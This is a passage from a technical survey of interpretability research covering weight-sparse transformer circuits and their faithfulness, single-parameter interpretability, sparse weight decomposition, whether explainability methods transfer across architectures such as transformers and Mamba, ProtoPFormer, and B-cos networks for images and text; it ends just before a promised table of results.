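The circuit first marks every opening bracket. An attention head then averages these marks over the text so far by giving all tokens equal weight. A second head compares this average with a threshold, and the model writes "]]" if the average is high enough.

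Averaging is a flawed way to count because the result depends on the length of the text. The table shows this with a mark of 1 for each opening bracket and a threshold of 0.15. These numbers are made up, but Gao and colleagues predicted the failures in the last two rows.

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | ] | ] |
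| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | ]] | ]] |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | ] | ]] |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | ]] | ] |

Both predicted failures occurred. An unmatched bracket in a comment made the model close a flat list with "]]", and the unpruned model closed nested lists with a single bracket when the lists were long enough. The errors on long lists tracked the activation of the node that stores the average. This is much better evidence for the explanation than a plausible label would be, because the explanation predicted mistakes on inputs that were not used to find the circuit.

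Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. They may compute the same average, though they could have failed for other reasons.

The drawing of this circuit has only seven nodes and four edges, but it simplifies the model more than the first drawing did. Gao and colleagues left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that they judged redundant, and rescaled two nodes to compensate. The remaining channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model, so this circuit would be hard to find without knowing the task. Some nodes also carry information in how strongly they activate. One has different values outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested list, so the label "in a list" would not distinguish flat lists from nested ones.

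The third circuit, for variables that hold a set or a string, was only partly clear. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code creates the variable, and a later head uses the name to look up the type. In more complex tasks generally, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though much less so than in dense models.

### Does pruning find the model's own circuits?

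A circuit that can do a task on its own may not be the one the model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model, as expected. On the third task, which was to tell questions from statements, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

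Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task. The circuit had to continue prompts like "when leo went to the woods," with "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. No sensible model does this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did so correctly more than 95% of the time. A real task, choosing "he" or "she" to match the name, needed about 10 nodes. The nonsense task's larger circuit is somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still very few.

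For example, suppose that after a male name, one node raises the logit for "is" by 5 and another lowers it by 5, so they cancel in the full model. If pruning removes only the second node, the remaining circuit confidently predicts "is", although the full model would not. The search selects nodes to lower the task loss, which favors such combinations.

Circuits for sensible tasks also differed from the full model. In the pronoun task, one attention head attended to the name in the full model but equally to every token in the pruned circuit. The circuit answered correctly only because its remaining nodes barely activated on anything except names. In the question task, one node separated questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model.

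The clearest failure involved sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori ran the search only on sentences with one male and one female name, where two different rules give the right pronoun:

| Names | Match the first name | Choose the opposite of the second name | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo, Mia | him | him | him |
| Leo, Alex (both male in these stories) | him | her | him |

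The full model was right in 81% of sentences with two names of the same gender, so it can't have been using the second rule. But many of the 77 searches that reached the target loss found a circuit that used only the second rule and failed on nearly all of these sentences. The searches differed only in their random starting values and the order of the data, so a researcher who ran just one could have reached a neat but wrong account of the model.

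Normalisation is part of the problem, as it was with SoLU. Suppose ten nodes each add 1 in the direction of the right answer, and the model's final vector has length 20. After rescaling to length one, the component in that direction is 10/20 = 0.5. If pruning keeps one of the ten nodes and shrinks the whole vector to length 2, the component is again 0.5, so that node seems to contribute as much as all ten did. When Drori made the pruned model use the full model's scaling factors, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in one model but worse in another, so this change doesn't solve the problem by itself.

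Unlike Gao and colleagues, Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of to their average, because this gave smaller circuits. He later thought that averages might have given more faithful circuits, though matching a pronoun to a name would then have taken about 100 nodes. His results therefore don't show that the circuits of Gao and colleagues are wrong, and predictions about the unpruned model based on their bracket circuit were correct. But Gao and colleagues had also reported that their circuits fall short of a stricter test, in which each supposedly irrelevant node takes on values from unrelated texts. They had found this test much harder to pass than mean ablation. The 16-fold figure may therefore partly reflect how easily pruning can assemble a working circuit from a sparse model's parts.

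Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed and that his results reveal little about sparse training itself. One reply to his post proposes a better test, in which an adversary tries to make the circuit fail by choosing which of the unwanted nodes to remove. In the example with the cancelling nodes, the adversary would leave in the node that lowers "is", and the nonsense circuit would stop working.

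### Testing one weight at a time

A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026), comes closer to testing sparse training itself because it doesn't use pruning. It took single nonzero weights from MLP layers and tested whether a short rule could describe when each one matters.

They set one weight to zero and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most. A language model read those passages and wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". Each rule then had to pass two checks:

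- Recovery: if the weight works only where the rule applies, how much of the damage from removing it disappears?
- Inverse: if the weight works only where the rule does not apply, how much of the damage disappears?

A good rule has a recovery near 100% and an inverse near 0%. Its score is either the recovery or 100% minus the inverse, whichever is smaller, and a rule passes with a score of at least 75%. The rule also can't apply to more than half of the text, which excludes rules like "always".

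Removing one weight from the Python model raised the loss by 0.00042 nats. Restoring it only at "import" and "from" undid all of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid none, so this rule for where the weight matters was nearly perfect. For another weight, the best rule covered items in single quotation marks inside a list. Restoring that weight only where the rule applied undid 34% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid 65%, so the rule failed to capture most of the weight's effect.

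A rule can also fit one sample of text by luck, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim scored each rule again on ten new samples. The robust rate in the last column counts a weight only if its rule's average score on these samples passes and is clearly above an uninformative rule's.

| Model | Rule passes on the text it came from | Passes on one new sample | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Python model from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
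| Sparse story model from Drori | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model from Drori | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest comparison, because they learned from the same text, and there the robust rate is about six times higher with sparse weights. The order of the four models stayed the same with three other language models writing the rules, but the rates themselves changed by up to 30 percentage points. They are better for comparing models than for saying how much of any one model people can understand. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 12–31% for the sparse models, which matches none of these columns.)

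Single weights in dense models also tend to have tiny effects, which are harder to measure and describe. This can't explain the whole gap, because the sparse models also did better among weights with similar-sized effects. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with large effects passed the robust test.

The rules can reveal structure that a neuron's label omits. A neuron in the Python model detects numbers, and its nine input weights include separate ones for numbers with one, two and three digits. A neuron in the sparse story model responds to verbs of speech such as "whispered", and some of its weights lower its activation for "thought" and "believed".

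Still, 85–90% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models failed the robust test. Some may have a clear purpose that the rules can't express, because the rules use only a few neighbouring tokens. One weight in the quotation-mark circuit scored −0.98 when its rule could use only the current token, and 0.83 when it could also use the eight tokens before it. Even a perfect rule would show only when a weight matters, such as at "import", and not what the weight computes there.

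### Why sparse training is so expensive

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Parity bottlenecks also require extra computing power, but much less.

A model with few nonzero weights still takes a lot of computing time, even though multiplying by zero is unnecessary, because today's chips get their speed from multiplying large, solid blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second in the circuits designed for such blocks, and about 60 trillion in the rest of its circuits. The nonzero weights are scattered through the matrix, so the fast circuits would mostly multiply zeros. The slower circuits could skip the zeros, but using them gives up most of the chip's speed.

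Training adds further inefficiencies. The optimiser has to track the zero weights too, because any of them might become nonzero again. The model also starts out dense and becomes sparse only gradually. Many neurons stop responding to any input during training, which wastes capacity.

Better software could reduce the gap, but Gao and colleagues think some of it would remain, because even a chip built for sparse models would need extra space for wiring that connects arbitrary pairs of numbers. They don't expect anyone to train a leading model this way. In a forum post announcing the work, Gao instead sets the goal of building one fully interpretable model of moderate size, about as capable as GPT-3 from 2020. Researchers could study it for patterns that might recur in larger models. A year later, in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still describe the amount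 of computation required and the limit of tens of millions of nonzero weights as unsolved problems.

Training with most weights at zero is harder to justify if ordinary models already contain compact circuits. Arora and colleagues found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control whether an ordinary language model made its verbs agree with their subjects, and their method needs no special training. However, each of those neurons has thousands of connections, so a list of 100 neurons is a much less complete account of the calculation than a circuit of nine edges.

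### Reaching models that already exist

Deleting a trained model's least important weights doesn't seem to be enough to make it easier to explain, at least in vision transformers, where *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that circuits got no smaller. Another approach is to finetune the model so that it adapts to having fewer connections. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) does this for attention and reports no loss in predictive performance, but it leaves the MLP layers as they were.

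Gao and colleagues tried to connect a fixed dense model to a sparse one by training the sparse model alongside it, with a "bridge" between the two before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder, which turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which does the reverse. The sparse model is trained to predict text, but training also pushes the bridges to translate accurately and the predictions to stay close to the dense model's when the computation starts in one model and switches to the other partway through.

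A researcher can then find a readable node in the sparse model and use it to edit the dense one. In one test, Gao and colleagues calculated how the activation of the node for quotation mark type would change if a double mark became a single one, and used the bridge to translate that change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In the other test, an edit based on a node for lines that should end in a colon also had the expected effect, but a weaker one.

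Both models had only four layers, and the team picked the nodes by hand. The results show that the bridge can find a direction with a predictable effect in the dense model, but not that the dense model goes through the same steps as the sparse one. A bridge is much like a sparse autoencoder whose features are another model's activations, and the dense model remains unchanged, so this is post-hoc explanation with the help of a model built for deep explanation.

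In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) replace a dense weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices, A and B, without using a second model. This puts a new set of units between the layer's inputs and outputs. Each unit is connected to a few inputs by the nonzero entries in its column of A, and to a few outputs by the nonzero entries in its row of B.

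Suppose three inputs represent the words "one", "two" and "three", three outputs promote "four", "five" and "six", and all nine weights between them are 1. A single unit that adds up the inputs and passes the sum to each output does exactly the same with six weights. It also has an obvious label, "small number". Real matrices are never this tidy, so the method uses thousands of units and accepts some error. By default it minimises the average of

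‖hW − hAB‖²

over activations h from a small sample of text, with a fixed limit on the number of nonzero entries in A and B. This concentrates accuracy on the inputs the model actually receives. A variant compares AB with W directly and needs no text at all.

Replacing one matrix in this way took a few thousand tokens of text to reach a low error, while methods that train a replacement network needed about a million. Yan and colleagues also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small. The errors added up to a loss of 3.90, and finetuning the nonzero entries reduced it to 3.44. A model they trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45, but needed 2.9 billion tokens where the decomposition and finetuning needed 21 million. (This leaves out the text that GPT-2 had originally learned from, which is reasonable if the model already exists.)

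On two of four tasks, the circuits from the two approaches were about equally small. On the other two, removing the circuit from the model trained from scratch did almost no harm, so pruning hadn't found what that model relied on, whereas the decomposed model's circuits passed this test. This isn't a fair test of sparse training at its best, because about a third of the weights were nonzero, compared with 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models from Gao and colleagues. The sparse connections do seem to matter, because the circuits needed more edges when Yan and colleagues split a matrix exactly into two dense ones.

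There is little evidence yet that people can interpret the new units. Yan and colleagues examined six units from a circuit that compares numbers and found that four seemed related to numbers, quantities or measurements. A different text sample, starting point or sparsity limit can produce different units. Yan and colleagues replaced only one matrix in the largest model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B.

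## Why a change made for one architecture may not work in another

Researchers have mostly tested each change on one family of networks, such as class activation maps on convolutional networks and SoLU on transformers. The methods may only work in the family where they began, or each team may just have used the networks it already had. Finding out which requires first defining "transfer".

### Three meanings of transfer

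When people say that a method transfers to another architecture, they may mean that engineers can apply the same procedure there, that explainability improves there too, or that trained parts of the old network work in the new one. Each of these can happen without the other two.

Suppose a team has a convolutional network that predicts 112 attributes of a bird and then predicts the species from them. The team now wants an equally explainable transformer.

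- Only the procedure transfers. The team adds a layer of 112 units to the transformer and trains it with the same losses. Training goes smoothly, but the units leak so much hidden information that the explanations are useless. The old weights don't fit the new layers.
- Only the gain transfers. The convolutional network owed its well-separated concepts to a whitening layer that took the place of batch normalisation. The transformer has no batch normalisation to replace, so the team adds a penalty to the loss instead. The concepts separate just as well, although the procedure is different and all the weights are new.
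- Only a trained part transfers. Another company sells access to a transformer that reports the same 112 attributes, but outsiders can't retrain it. The team feeds the attributes into its old final layer, which still names the species correctly. The transformer itself is no easier to explain than before.

Something like the first case has happened with post-hoc methods. Alber (2019), in *Software and application patterns for explanation methods*, ran the same explanation code on several image classifiers. It worked on all of them, but the quality of the heat maps varied a lot, and some methods gave very sparse maps for deeper networks. The comparison used only one photograph, so it shows that quality can vary but not how often it does.

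### The argument for limits

The case for expecting a method to fail in another family has three premises:

1. The method relies on some component of the network.
2. Networks in the other family lack this component or use it differently.
3. Nothing else in those networks can play the same role.

If all three are true, engineers can't apply the procedure there.

The first premise holds for most deep explanation, because changing a network means changing some part of it. The table lists what several methods need.

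| Method | What it needs | Where that is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Class activation maps | Feature maps that keep the layout of an image, followed by averaging and a linear layer | Text models, and image transformers that classify from one summary token |
| Prototype networks | Vectors that each describe one part of the image | Networks whose deep layers mix information from the whole image |
| Concept whitening | A layer like batch normalisation, with a fixed mean and scaling after training | Most transformers, which use LayerNorm or RMSNorm |
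| B-cos networks | Layers without bias terms that become linear once the input is fixed | Most ready-made networks |
| SoLU | MLP neurons, with a nonlinearity on the layer's coordinates | The residual stream, and networks without MLP layers |
| Training with most weights at zero | Normalisation that leaves zeros at zero, if activations are to be sparse too | Transformers with LayerNorm |
| Concept bottlenecks | Concept labels for the training data | Any subject that nobody has labelled |

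The last row is unrelated to architecture. A concept bottleneck requires little of the network itself, which is one reason Madsen and colleagues could add their concept module to both autoregressive and diffusion models. The module needs only a vector for each position and a linear output head, which both kinds of model have. However, both were transformers, so the experiment didn't test whether the module works in another architecture family.

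The second premise is often true as well. Mamba, for example, is a state-space language model. A transformer's attention layers can draw on every earlier token, whereas Mamba processes the text in order and compresses it into a state of fixed size. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Universality* that Mamba has hardly any counterpart to a transformer's MLP neurons. Two architectures can also share a type of component that behaves differently in each. LayerNorm, for instance, lacks the fixed scaling that concept whitening relies on to keep its axes in place.

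The third premise, that no substitute exists, is much harder to establish, because failing to find one is weak evidence that there is none. Mamba has no separate MLP layers, but it applies a nonlinearity to individual coordinates inside its blocks, so an engineer could try a SoLU-like function there. An image transformer has no feature maps in the usual sense, but its patches form a grid, and an engineer could average their vectors. The result might not show where in the image the evidence was, however, because attention has already moved information between patches.

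Some apparent limits exist only because researchers haven't yet adapted a method to a new architecture. Alber describes a group of post-hoc methods that work backwards through a network and need a separate rule for each type of layer. Researchers designed many of them for fully connected layers, then wrote rules for convolutions and other new layers. In 2019, attention layers were still a problem for most of these methods. Tests that year would have shown that they didn't transfer to transformers, partly because nobody had worked out good rules yet.

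Even a sound version of the argument would show only that the procedure doesn't transfer. A different procedure might still produce the same gain. A network can also have every component in the table and still gain nothing, as with the leaking transformer above.

### When individual coordinates mean nothing

The least obvious requirement in the table, a nonlinearity, comes from a fact about linear layers that Elhage and colleagues use to explain why some parts of a transformer have neurons worth interpreting and others don't.

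Suppose one linear layer turns an input x into activations h = W₁x, and the next turns these into an output y = W₂h. Take any matrix M that has an inverse, and insert M and M⁻¹ between the two layers:

y = W₂M⁻¹MW₁x = W₂W₁x

The output is the same because M⁻¹ undoes M, but the activations are now MW₁x instead of W₁x, so every coordinate may have changed. The network can stay the same size, because an engineer can store MW₁ as the first layer's weights and W₂M⁻¹ as the second's.

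For example, suppose the first of two units responds to birds and the second to water, and the score for "duck" is the sum of their activations. If M is the rotation with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), the weights for "duck" change from (1, 1) to (1.4, −0.2).

| Input | Original activations | Rotated activations | "Duck" score in both networks | Rotated network's score with a ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
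| Bird | (5, 0) | (3, −4) | 5 | 4.2 |
| Water | (0, 5) | (4, 3) | 5 | 5 |
| Bird and water | (5, 5) | (7, −1) | 10 | 9.8 |

Someone inspecting the original network would label its units "bird" and "water". In the rotated network, the first unit responds to both, while the second unit's activation falls for birds and rises for water, so both units look polysemantic. Yet both networks detect ducks equally well, and training to predict ducks doesn't favor either one.

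A ReLU between the layers removes this freedom. It doesn't change the original activations, because none are negative, but it sets the rotated network's −4 and −1 to zero, so M and M⁻¹ no longer cancel and two of the scores change. Reordering the units or multiplying each by a positive number is still possible, but neither mixes birds with water.

Elhage and colleagues say that a layer has a privileged basis if something in the architecture makes its coordinate directions different from other directions. MLP activations have one, but token embeddings, the residual stream and the vectors inside attention heads don't. A privileged basis makes it plausible that features will line up with individual neurons, although superposition can still spread a feature across several. Without one, there is no reason to expect this alignment.

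In the residual stream, M generally has to be a rotation, because normalisation depends on a vector's length and a rotation preserves it. The learned weights in the normalisation layers complicate this. They multiply each coordinate separately, so *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) lists them among the few things that can single out coordinates there. An engineer can often remove this complication by merging the weights into the next weight matrix.

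A lack of fixed axes limits methods that read coordinates a network already has, but it is less of a problem for methods that give coordinates a meaning during training. In a concept bottleneck, the loss compares a specific unit with the label "red crown", so rotating the layer would increase the loss. Training with most weights at zero also favours particular axes, because a rotation would generally turn zeros into other numbers. Engineers could therefore create fixed axes in a part of the network that doesn't have any, although this might reduce accuracy.

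The derivation shows what the architecture permits, but training may still favour some axes. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* by comparing the residual streams of 12 language models, including three sizes of Mamba. Using some of 627 sentences, they matched each coordinate in one model with the most similar coordinate in another, then measured the correlation between matched coordinates on the remaining sentences. They repeated the matching after randomly rotating one model's activations.

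The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after rotation. The difference is tiny, but it had the same sign in all 12 pairs of models and grew from close to zero during training. One possible cause is the optimiser Adam, which scales the update separately for each weight, making the updates depend on the choice of axes even when the architecture doesn't.

The original axes still matched far less well than the best rotation the researchers could find. According to de Varda and colleagues, earlier work found that the axes of convolutional image networks came much closer to the best possible match. A method that reads single coordinates may therefore recover more from an image classifier than from a language model's residual stream, even before considering which layers the two share.

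### Differences between two training runs

Trained parts can fail to transfer even when the architecture stays the same. Training starts from random weights and usually uses the data in a random order, so two runs end with different weights. Reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change the network's output if the next layer's weights are reordered to match, so neuron 12 in one run might have the same role as neuron 873 in another. A list of neuron labels from the first run would then be wrong for the second.

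Training runs can also differ in ways that no reordering would fix. If every woodpecker in the training photographs has a red crown and a long beak, one network may learn to rely mostly on the crown and another on the beak. Only the first is likely to miss a woodpecker whose crown is hidden, but both get the same score on photographs similar to the training ones, so accuracy doesn't show which feature a network relies on.

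Research on language models has found such differences. Wang and colleagues note that earlier work found a close match for only 1–5% of neurons across transformers trained from different random seeds. *Position* (2026), an argument for studying how networks develop during training, cites work in which the overall mechanism stayed the same while the neurons carrying it out changed considerably. In another study it cites, the attention heads that mattered most for distinguishing word senses were in different layers in different runs.

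In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) tested whether a sparse autoencoder trained on one copy of a model works on another. The nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model, differed only in their random seeds. An autoencoder trained on one copy did worse on another copy's activations than guessing their average. McCann then used one batch of text to calculate the rotation that best matched the two copies' activations. After this one rotation, the autoencoder worked almost as well as it did on the copy it was trained on.

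McCann concludes that the copies compute the same function in randomly rotated coordinates. The recovery is strong evidence that a rotation accounts for most of the mismatch. But another result is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. Feature directions in autoencoders from different copies had an average best cosine similarity above 0.9, where 1 means identical. In 512 dimensions, a random rotation should rarely leave any two unrelated directions with a similarity much above 0.2. McCann also studied only very small models.

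Some variation comes from the autoencoder rather than the model, as Delisle and Tan found with GPT-2. Barez and colleagues report that rare features vary the most, while frequent ones with clear meanings tend to reappear after retraining. So if an autoencoder's features from a convolutional network don't match those from a transformer, architecture is only one possible reason. Before attributing the mismatch to architecture, researchers need to know how well the features match between two runs of the same architecture, and between two autoencoders trained on the same run.

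### Features that different architectures share

Wang and colleagues compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with a 130-million-parameter Mamba model trained on the same dataset with the same tokenizer. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after every layer of each model and recorded when each feature was active across a million tokens. For every Pythia feature, they then found the Mamba feature with the most similar pattern of activity.

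| Where they looked for a match | What differs | Average correlation of the best match |
|---|---|---|
| New autoencoders on the same Pythia model | Autoencoder training | 0.81 |
| Another Pythia model | Autoencoder and model training | 0.76 |
| Mamba | Autoencoder training, model training and architecture | 0.74 |

Changing the architecture lowered the average by only 0.02 more than changing the random seed did. A feature in one of Pythia's 12 layers usually had its match about the same fraction of the way through Mamba's 24 layers. But the researchers found almost no similarity when they compared Pythia's MLP neurons directly with the nearest equivalent in Mamba. The two models seem to represent much the same things along different directions.

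Two details make the result less impressive. Mamba has twice as many layers, so the search had twice as many candidates there, and a larger search finds better matches by luck. The closest matches were also mostly simple features, such as one active only on a particular word or punctuation mark. Any competent language model probably needs such features. More complex features tended to have correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, often because two features with the same theme were strongest on different examples.

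Wang and colleagues also compared induction circuits in a transformer and Mamba. An induction circuit helps a model continue repeated patterns. For example, if "Ada Lovelace" appeared earlier in a text, the circuit helps the model predict "Lovelace" after the next "Ada". Mamba's circuit has a similar structure, but often stores information about a token one position later than the token itself. A researcher who knew the transformer's circuit would know what to look for in Mamba, but would look at the wrong position unless they allowed for this shift.

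A more recent comparison provides very little evidence that Mamba and Pythia learn similar features. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, report that 99.98% of Mamba's features align with a feature in a Pythia model. They scored each pair by dividing the number of tokens on which both features were active by the number on which at least one was, and counted any score above 0.35 as strong alignment. But no pair scored above 0.41, and they chose the threshold after seeing the range of scores. Two unrelated features that were each active on half of all tokens would score 0.33 by chance. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that they had no baseline of random pairs, so the 99.98% can't be compared with the alignment expected by chance.

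Chance also affects the evidence for a broader claim, the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they grow, even if some learn from images and others from text. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show that common measures of similarity rise with the width of the networks, even for unrelated representations. Deeper networks also have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers often report the most similar pair, which can raise the score by chance. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled one network's inputs, so that a picture of a woodpecker might be paired with a sentence about a teapot, and measured how much similarity remained.

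After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Inputs still had the same neighbours in different networks, but the distances between them differed. If this also holds for two image classifiers, the training photographs most similar to a new one might be much the same in both. A prototype network's similarity scores would be less likely to carry over, because they depend on the distances.

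When two models share features, researchers can sometimes translate between them. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, learned a linear map, plus a constant shift, between the residual streams of a small and a larger model from the same series, and used it to move a trained autoencoder from one to the other. The autoencoder needed further training, but this took 30–50% less computation than training one from scratch. They also moved vectors that make a model answer in another language, which worked well for some languages and badly for others.

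Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained one dictionary of features on two models from different companies, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Both are transformers, despite the paper's title. They used the dictionary to translate a vector that makes Llama flatter its users, and the translated vector had a similar effect on Qwen. They also found features that seemed to exist in only one model, such as one in Qwen that promotes the Chinese government's positions. A direct linear map failed to transfer that feature's effect to Llama. Because they set aside 5% of the dictionary for model-specific features in advance, the study doesn't measure how common such features are.

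Shared features therefore make some interpretability work easier to reuse across architectures. A list of concepts that suits one language model will probably suit another, because the second is likely to represent many of the same concepts. A direction for one concept may also work in a new model after translation. But a change to the network may depend on a layer that the new model lacks, and shared features don't make neurons readable. Wang and colleagues found the matching features by applying autoencoders to two trained models whose neurons hardly matched. Their result gives no reason to expect that a change like SoLU, which made a transformer's neurons easier to interpret, would do the same in Mamba.

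### Methods that never look inside

Some post-hoc methods avoid these problems completely. LIME, the system DARPA gave as its example of model induction, needs only a network's inputs and outputs. Alber describes how it explains the label of an image:

1. Divide the image into segments, such as areas of similar colour.
2. Make about 1,000 copies, each with a random selection of segments greyed out.
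3. Run the network on every copy and record the score for the label.
4. Fit a simple linear model that predicts the score from which segments are visible, giving more weight to copies that are close to the original.

Each segment's weight in the linear model is its importance. If hiding the bird's head usually lowers the score for "woodpecker" by 0.6 and hiding the branch makes no difference, the head gets a weight of about 0.6 and the branch gets about zero. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2021) explains that LIME doesn't need the network's gradients. It would work just as well on a convolutional network, a transformer or a program that isn't a neural network.

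LIME is slow because it runs the network about 1,000 times for each explanation, and it still needs image segments that people recognise. Greying out segments can also produce images unlike any the network saw in training, and different networks may react to these differently. Even with LIME, therefore, the procedure transfers more reliably than the quality of the explanation.

The bigger drawback is that LIME can't distinguish between two networks that give the same outputs. It would produce identical explanations for the two duck networks without a ReLU if it used the same random copies, although one has a unit for birds and the other doesn't. Deep explanation aims to produce networks like the one with the bird unit, so its methods have to take a network's internals into account.

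## Tests of moving a method to another architecture

When vision transformers began to rival convolutional networks at classifying images, anyone who wanted an explainable classifier had to keep using convolutional networks or adapt a method to transformers. This gave researchers a practical reason to move methods between architectures, so the best evidence about such transfer comes from image classification.

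### Prototypes that drift to the background

ProtoPNet compares parts of a photograph with learned prototypes, so it needs vectors that each describe one part. A vision transformer seems to provide these, because it keeps a vector for each patch of the image. It also has a class token, an extra vector that gathers information from all the patches and is normally used to classify the image. *ProtoPFormer* (Xue, Huang and colleagues, 2022) removed the class token from three vision transformers and attached ProtoPNet's prototype layer to the patch vectors.

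Accuracy on uncropped photographs of 200 bird species hardly suffered:

| Backbone | Ordinary network | ProtoPNet | ProtoPFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 80.6% | 81.4% | 82.3% |
| DeiT-S | 84.3% | 84.0% | 84.9% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 84.0% | 84.0% | 84.8% |

The explanations were much worse. Prototypes often matched the background, and their matches on the bird were scattered. Two other prototype designs learned to identify dog breeds partly by the grass around the dogs. Xue and colleagues attribute this to attention, which lets every patch vector take in information from anywhere in the image. Judged only by its accuracy on birds, ProtoPNet would have seemed to work on transformers.

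Their redesign, ProtoPFormer, differs from ProtoPNet in four main ways:

- It keeps the class token and compares it with "global" prototypes, which represent the whole bird. "Local" prototypes still compare themselves with patches, and the answer combines both scores.
- It hides the background from the last layer. To find the background, it multiplies the attention weights along each path through the earlier layers. If patch A passes information to patch B with weight 0.5, and B passes it to the class token with weight 0.4, this path adds 0.2 to A's influence. For birds, the network keeps the 81 most influential patches out of 196.
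- A new loss penalises local prototypes whose matches are spread out or too close to those of another prototype for the same species.
- It leaves out projection, the step that replaces each prototype with a patch from a real training photograph.

Suppose a prototype matches two patches in the same row equally well. If they are in columns 2 and 12, their centre is column 7 and their variance is about 25, so the new loss imposes a large penalty. If they are in columns 6 and 8, the centre is the same but the variance is only about 1, so there is little or no penalty.

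ProtoPFormer was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network on all three backbones, for dogs and cars as well as birds. In the example heat maps, its prototypes respond to heads, bellies and feet. These heat maps are the main evidence that its explanations are better, but a count of how often each prototype matches the same body part would be stronger evidence.

The redesign also gives up part of the appeal of ProtoPNet's explanations. It omits projection, which reduced accuracy on transformers, so a prototype no longer equals any real patch and "this looks like that" can't point to an exact match. It masks the background only at the last layer, after attention has mixed the patches many times, so the remaining vectors may still contain information about the background.

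Other explainable designs fared worse in the same comparison. ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, was 12–14 points less accurate on birds than the ordinary transformers. ConceptTransformer, which relies on named attributes, lost about five points even though it was designed for transformers.

### B-cos networks in vision transformers

B-cos networks are easier to move because they don't depend on a particular kind of layer. For any given input, every step must be a linear map with no bias term.

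Attention can meet this requirement because, for a given image, its output is a fixed weighted sum of the tokens' values. Suppose a token gives attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2 to two tokens with values 5 and 10. The output is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6, of which the first token contributed 4 and the second 2. A different image would produce different weights. LayerNorm also meets it if engineers remove the constant it usually adds at the end. Subtracting the mean is linear, and so is dividing by the standard deviation, which is a fixed number once the input is known.

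*B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* combines B-cos layers with attention and normalisation. For both transformers and newer convolutional designs, it reports ImageNet accuracy similar to that of ordinary networks. Both the procedure and the gain in explainability carried over to transformers.

In a B-cos transformer, the contributions still add up exactly to the output, but their calculation treats the attention weights as fixed. If a patch affects the answer only by changing where the network attends, its contribution doesn't include that effect, so the map can leave out part of the reason for an answer.

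Training large B-cos networks from scratch would be impractical. *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) instead converts a trained network by changing its layers and finetuning it. This took much less training than starting from scratch and gave equally good explanations. *Align Once to Explain* (2026) converts large pretrained vision transformers without labels by aligning the new network's features with the original's. This takes 100 to 1,000 times less data than training from scratch, and engineers can reuse the converted backbone for several tasks.

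### B-cos networks for text

In *B-cos LM*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) extended the method from images to text. (This is a different Wang from the one who led the comparison of Pythia and Mamba.) They converted BERT and two related transformers, which can classify text, for example by labelling a news article "sport" or "business".

To convert the model, Wang and colleagues removed all bias terms, including those in LayerNorm and attention, and replaced the linear layers with B-cos layers. They also removed a nonlinear function from the final classifier because it made the explanations numerically unstable. They then trained the model to adapt to its new layers and learn its task at the same time, whereas Arya and colleagues had started from networks that could already do their task.

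Accuracy fell by about one percentage point on news topics and hate speech, and from 94.1% to 89.9% on film reviews. Extra training on unlabelled text before training on the task raised accuracy on film reviews to 91.8%, recovering part of the loss.

To test the explanations, Wang and colleagues masked the words that each explanation ranked highest and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. They averaged the fall over masks covering 10% to 90% of the words. A larger fall suggests the explanation had found words the model relied on. The table gives the fall in percentage points.

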